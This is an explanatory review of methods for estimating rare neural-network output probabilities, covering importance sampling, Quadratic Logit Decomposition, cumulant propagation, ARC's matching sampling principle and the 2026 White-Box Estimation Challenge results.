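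For much rarer failures there are no ordinary examples to use, and Parulekar and Liu found that importance sampling often returns zero as well. A correction can then make a good estimate worse. Suppose an estimator has learned how often a hash begins with a given number of zero bits, and correctly predicts $2^{-60}$ for 60 zero bits. The sampler finds no such input for any of the models it checks, so every fresh label is zero. With $\lambda=1$, the correction subtracts the correct prediction and leaves an estimate of zero. Choosing $\lambda$ from the data doesn't help, because labels that are all zero have no correlation with the predictions, so the best $\lambda$ appears to be zero and the estimate is again zero.

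## Estimates derived from a network's weights without labels

A mechanistic estimator avoids the dilemma over labels because it computes the probability from the network's weights. Existing mechanistic estimators beat sampling on wide, shallow networks with random weights. They do worse on deep networks, and researchers have only begun to extend them to trained ones.

### Building a rare output from common activations

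Quadratic Logit Decomposition, from Wu and Hilton, goes part of the way. It needs only ordinary runs of the model and has four steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the final activations, the vector from which the model computes every token's score.
2. Rescale these vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and find the shortest vector that would put the target token on top.
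3. Split each recorded vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$. The rescaling makes the two parts uncorrelated.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations that put the target on top.

With 65,536 runs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations of $a$ and $b$. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that put the target on top form a single interval, so the computer can sort the $a$ values once and count how many fall inside each interval, instead of testing every combination.

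Suppose the behavior has probability $10^{-8}$ and requires an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each occurring in one input in 10,000. The runs then contain about 6.5 of each, giving about 43 successful combinations, or $10^{-8}$ of the total. If all the rarity were in $a$, the runs would almost certainly contain no suitable $a$, and combining values from different runs would not help. Wu and Hilton therefore looked for a direction that splits the rarity about equally between $a$ and $b$.

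The method treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If the two unusual values coincide once in a million inputs instead of once in 100 million, the estimate is 100 times too low, and the runs would have only a 6 percent chance of containing such a coincidence. The method also isn't fully mechanistic, since it assumes the sampled activations are representative.

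### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average of each output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) without using any samples, where the inputs are independent standard normal numbers. An MLP is a simple network that alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying an activation function, such as ReLU, to each neuron.

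The method summarizes the activations' distribution by its cumulants and passes these through the network. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order are the variances and covariances, and third-order describe skew and three-way dependence. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. The user chooses the highest order $K$ to track.

With $K=2$, the summary is a list of means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ changes them to

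$$\mu\to W\mu,\qquad \Sigma\to W\Sigma W^{\top},$$

which is exact. The ReLU step is an approximation, because it treats the incoming values as normally distributed. For a neuron whose input has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is then

$$\sigma\,\varphi(m/\sigma)+m\,\Phi(m/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of falling below a given value. A similar formula gives the variance. For two different neurons, the method multiplies their covariance by the probability that each one is active.

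If the inputs to two neurons have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, their outputs after ReLU each have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Each neuron is active half the time, so the method estimates the covariance of the outputs as $0.1\times0.5\times0.5=0.025$, close to the exact value of 0.0258. The method repeats these two steps until it reaches the network's output, and the mean there is its estimate.

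The covariance rule keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. In a wide network, different neurons have small covariances, so the later terms hardly matter. A neuron's own variance is not small, and the rule would put it at 0.25 instead of 0.341. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate treatment of variances and a related adjustment, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

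Width also helps because each neuron's input sums contributions from all the neurons in the previous layer. Sums of many small contributions are close to normally distributed, and tracking higher cumulants corrects for the remaining deviation.

### How much faster than sampling

For networks of fixed depth with $n$ neurons per layer, Wu and colleagues prove that their best method reaches a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the speedup is proportional to the width. The proof assumes random weights, polynomial activation functions, and a target error so small that sampling would need roughly $n^2$ or more runs to reach it.

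They also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, with reference values from $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs. With four hidden layers, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with fewer than 1/100 as many arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

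To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a check of whether a value exceeds 3. They allowed random sampling about as many operations as the third-order method used, which was enough for 5,695 runs. Sampling does worse than always estimating zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, around $2\times10^{-6}$, the mechanistic estimates still had a typical error under 30 percent. They were more accurate than every alternative down to about $2\times10^{-8}$. At still lower probabilities, no method was much better than estimating zero.

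A formula for a slightly skewed distribution suggests why the accuracy runs out. If $Z$ has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and skew $\gamma$, the first correction to the normal tail gives

$$\Pr(Z>t)\approx 1-\Phi(t)+\frac{\gamma}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,\varphi(t).$$

With a skew of 0.1, the correction raises the probability of exceeding 3 from 0.00135 to 0.00194. At $t=6$, the normal distribution gives about $10^{-9}$, but the correction is $3.5\times10^{-9}$, so a skew of $-0.1$ would give a negative probability there. Farther into the tail, an estimator needs more cumulants to get even the order of magnitude right.

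The same experiment helps explain why Wu and Hilton's Gaussian baseline did so poorly. Most of the error in a similar baseline, which used only each value's mean and variance, came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Estimating the third cumulant by sampling improved the results, and calculating it from the weights improved them more.

#### Depth and training

Cumulant propagation, unlike sampling, becomes less accurate as a network gets deeper, because each layer adds an approximation error that later layers pass on. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with $L$ hidden layers the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. With $K=3$, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight. In their tests at width 256, the fourth-order versions were already worse than sampling with eight hidden layers.

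Training is a harder obstacle because it can make particular high-order cumulants important, whereas random weights keep them small. For example, three neurons that jointly detect a trigger create a three-way dependence that would rarely arise by chance. The input distribution must also have a known formula, and the distribution of real user prompts does not have one.

Because the estimates are differentiable, a developer can train on them directly. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by minimizing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with the same compute. They suggest that bias may be the cause, because a mechanistic estimate can err in the same direction at every step, while sampling errors vary between steps and partly cancel.

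### A trained network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of very small trained networks that researchers can use to test such methods. The networks in one family take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The version for two numbers has 10 parameters and is wrong on about one input in 13,000. Its weights place the boundary between its two answers almost exactly where the numbers are equal. The errors fill a thin wedge between this boundary and the correct one, and the angle of the wedge gives the error rate. Calculating the rate this way takes a handful of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. For three numbers and 32 parameters, ARC's researchers could roughly match the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights.

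The researchers could not calculate the accuracy of a network with ten input numbers and 432 parameters from its weights. The trained network was 95.3 percent accurate. They worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one position left out. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers couldn't untangle, and the small errors in each neuron's description add up. They did learn enough to build a better network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99 percent accuracy.

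This network is wrong on 4.7 percent of inputs, which is common enough that 10,000 random runs measure its error rate to within about 5 percent of its true value. ARC has posed an open challenge to match sampling on this network, and says it would consider a solution for most of the larger models in the collection "a major research breakthrough".

### The matching sampling principle and its advice

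ARC nevertheless believes that good mechanistic estimates exist for every network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. Its first version says that each architecture has an estimator $G$, and each set of weights $\theta$ has an advice string $\pi$ no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, with these properties:

- Given $\theta$, $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, $G$ takes about as much time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
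- Its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with the same number of runs.
- It is mechanistic.

The advice is meant to describe structure that would be hard to find in the weights. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with probability $10^{-6}$, and the advice includes the fact that they are independent. A few million samples are then enough to roughly estimate the catastrophe's probability, $10^{-18}$, because $G$ can estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results.

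But as stated, the advice could simply contain the answer, and $G$ could copy it. ARC's revised principle gives the network two inputs, a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and asks for the average over $x$ in a randomly chosen context:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

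This change distinguishes an estimator from a label. A label is a stored answer, useful only for the question it answers. A 100-bit context allows about $10^{30}$ possible questions, far too many for the advice to store an answer to each. To do well on a random question, $G$ has to compute answers that aren't stored.

The limits on length and time would allow the advice to be a neural network trained on importance sampling labels. Only the requirement that $G$ be mechanistic rules out such a learned estimator, and it also rules out sampling, which meets the other two requirements automatically. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a network takes $n$-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs that an estimator checks. A sampler would report an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator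 would report $100/2^n$, because it has no basis for extrapolating from the checked inputs to the unchecked ones.

Matching sampling is also a weak requirement for rare events. With 65,536 runs and a true probability of $10^{-9}$, sampling has a typical error of about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, over a hundred times the probability itself. An estimator that always outputs zero has a smaller error. ARC hopes that any method able to match sampling on every network would have to use structure so well that it would far outperform sampling on trained ones. The results on random MLPs are consistent with that hope, but they don't test it on trained networks.

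#### Building the advice during training

Advice is useful only if it can be found, so the "train and explain" version of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) principle adds a program that tracks a network's training and builds the advice as training proceeds. The program uses at most a fixed multiple of the compute that training uses. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the inductive step is an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step.

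This is amortization within one model, with each new context as a new case. Suppose training uses a billion sequences, each taking as much compute as three forward passes, including the backward pass. If producing the advice takes as much compute as training, it takes the equivalent of three billion forward passes. If answering a question directly takes 65,536 passes, the advice saves compute only after about 46,000 questions about that model, even if answers that use it take no compute. The principle allows each answer to take as long as sampling, so the benefit might be better accuracy instead of lower compute.

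Each new model would need its own advice, whereas a learned estimator might carry over from one model to the next. But a program that monitors training can record facts that nobody could recover from the finished weights, such as whether a stored hash came from a real password. The Alignment Research Center accepts that the estimator may have to use such statements without verifying them.

In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. The advice stores the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network, and ARC believes a program could learn them while the network trains. The estimator still has to sum an infinite series built from those coefficients, and ARC did not yet have an efficient way to do this in general.

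### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reported on a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling shrinks like $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on as the number of runs grows, so the errors have an infinite sum. The conjecture was that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum, which amounts to a speedup that grows with the logarithm of the budget.

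They found such estimators for three problems:

- the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula of a standard type (a $k$-CNF)
- the value of a contraction of random tensors, which multiplies arrays of random numbers together and sums over shared indices
- the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, even in the worst case

But an internal OpenAI model, working with ARC, found a counterexample to the general claim, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. The counterexample disproves only a version of the claim that counts how often an estimator queries a random function. Extending the result to ordinary computation may require a standard assumption that certain problems are hard, so Hilton and colleagues call the main conjecture "very likely false".

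The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that estimators do as well as sampling. But it makes the principle's undefined term, "mechanistic", harder to replace. If it were always possible to strictly outperform sampling, researchers could have told AI systems to search for estimators that do so, without defining the term. Even where outperformance is possible, it is an imperfect test of whether an estimator is mechanistic, because some structured forms of sampling also pass. Hilton and colleagues describe the result as a small negative update on ARC's overall plan, and they consider the roughly one person-year they spent on the conjecture a strategic mistake.

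### A contest with plentiful labels

For rare failures in language models, it is hard to tell whether a learned component fails because learning doesn't suit the task or because good labels are scarce. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd ran a competition on a task where labels are easy to make. They asked entrants to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks from their weights, by any method they liked (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants could generate as many networks as they wanted and measure the true averages by running each on, say, a hundred million inputs. The averages are not rare-event probabilities, so the contest tests learned corrections in general and not their accuracy in the tail.

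In the first phase, each network had 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, and the compute budget was enough for about 65,000 forward passes. *Everything we measured on the White-Box ARC Estimation Challenge*, one participant's collection of results, gives the scoring rule as

$$\text{score}=\text{mean squared error}\times\max(0.1,\;C/B),$$

where $C$ is the compute used, $B$ is the budget and lower scores are better. Doubling the number of random samples halves the error but doubles $C$, so plain sampling gets about the same score with anything from a tenth of the budget to all of it.

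ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic, but the best-scoring entries with published write-ups relied on sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread directions. Directions are enough because doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output. Team Puffi's *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* combined structured sampling with a fitted control variate, whose average came from a mechanistic calculation for the early layers.

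Two write-ups improved cumulant propagation itself. In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, pscamillo multiplied the second-order estimate by one fitted number. In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, a second write-up from Team Puffi, Cipo added fitted fourth-order terms to the third-order method. The table gives scores on the contest's public networks.

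| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi | Structured sampling with a fitted control variate | $0.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| skye_nygaard | Structured sampling | $1.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Reference | Random sampling | $6.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Cipo | Third-order method with fitted fourth-order terms | $16.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| pscamillo | Second-order method times one fitted number | $24.5\times10^{-7}$ |

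Depth is the main reason the mechanistic entries did badly. Cipo reports that by layer 32, the standard third-order method has more than ten times the error of random sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* starts with a mechanistic estimator and ends with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

#### Which learned corrections helped

The smallest learned component was pscamillo's single scaling factor. The second-order method overestimates the final averages by nearly the same proportion on every network, so multiplying them by about 0.992 cuts the squared error to roughly a third. The factor also worked on networks that weren't used to fit it, and it adds no operations. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator*, the forum post that accompanies the write-up, says that most of the write-up records attempts to find a better correction that also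 takes little compute.

Larger corrections had mixed results. The participant jamesrahenry compiled them in *A technique census of Phase 1*, with help from a language model, so most of its figures are secondhand. One of the largest gains it lists is from jamesrahenry's own entry, which applied a correction at every layer and reduced the error about 8.4-fold compared with the uncorrected method. jamesrahenry fitted the correction using the states that the corrected estimator passes through from layer to layer.

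Many corrections that entrants fitted separately and then added to a finished estimator failed on new networks. The census lists one set that was 3.5 times worse outside the data used to fit it. In another case, a model trained to predict the remaining error in the final layer slightly increased that error on held-out networks.

The census attributes the difference to errors in successive layers that partly cancel. A correction at layer 10 changes what layer 11 receives, and can remove an error that was offsetting another one. A correction fitted to the original estimator's errors is therefore wrong once it is applied. Fitting the correction while it is running avoids this. A learned correction to a sampler's proposal would also need to be fitted while running, because changing the proposal changes which samples come next.

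Cipo's method shows how much fitted coefficients can improve a mechanistic formula. A complete table of fourth-order cumulants for 256 neurons has about four billion entries, so Cipo rebuilds an approximation after every layer from at most four matrices. It uses a formula from cosmology for how large-scale fluctuations change the statistics of smaller regions. The coefficients that combine the matrices are fitted to measured cumulants, and a small neural network corrects the drift in the averages at later layers.

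On 30 new networks, the complete method had 77 percent less squared error than the third-order method, and 48 percent less than a full fourth-order method that needs about 200 times as many operations. The complete method's error was still 7.9 times that of structured sampling and 2.9 times that of random sampling. The samplers used twice as many operations as the complete method, so with equal compute its error would be about 1.5 times that of random sampling.

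The neural network doesn't account for the whole 77 percent. The census suggests that all the coefficients were fitted on 160 networks, but Cipo says this only of the drift correction. With the fourth-order terms switched off and the drift correction left on, the error was about 36 percent below that of the third-order method, but other changes also contributed to this reduction. Cipo doesn't report the effect of the drift correction alone.

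In a later experiment, Cipo refitted the same terms to the correction they make to the next layer's averages, instead of to fourth-order cumulants as in the original fit. In an earlier version of the method, this lowered the error by another 13.6 percent, with improvements on 26 of 30 networks.

None of the seven families of technique in the census trains a network to predict the averages directly from the weights, even though labels were plentiful. The successful learned parts were small, and a formula or a sampler did most of the calculation. However, the census covers only published methods. One participant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all without a write-up.

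#### Results still missing

AIcrowd ran each first-phase entry on 50 public and 50 private networks, according to a reply in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*. The private results matter because an entry can be tuned to the public networks. An August 18 update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that a final rescoring removed the two leading entries, whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain. The organizers had not announced the private results by then. The second phase closed on October 17, 2026, and as of early December no official results for either phase appear to be public.

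The second phase suited mechanistic methods better. According to AIcrowd, its networks had 1,024 neurons per layer and only 16 layers, so the ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture is right, this lowers the bound on the third-order method's error by a factor of 512. One second-phase entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), weighted a form of covariance propagation at 75 percent and random sampling at 25 percent. On 100 public networks, its error was 25 percent lower than its baseline's. If the two parts' errors are independent and average zero, those weights are best when the sampler's squared error is three times that of the mechanistic part.
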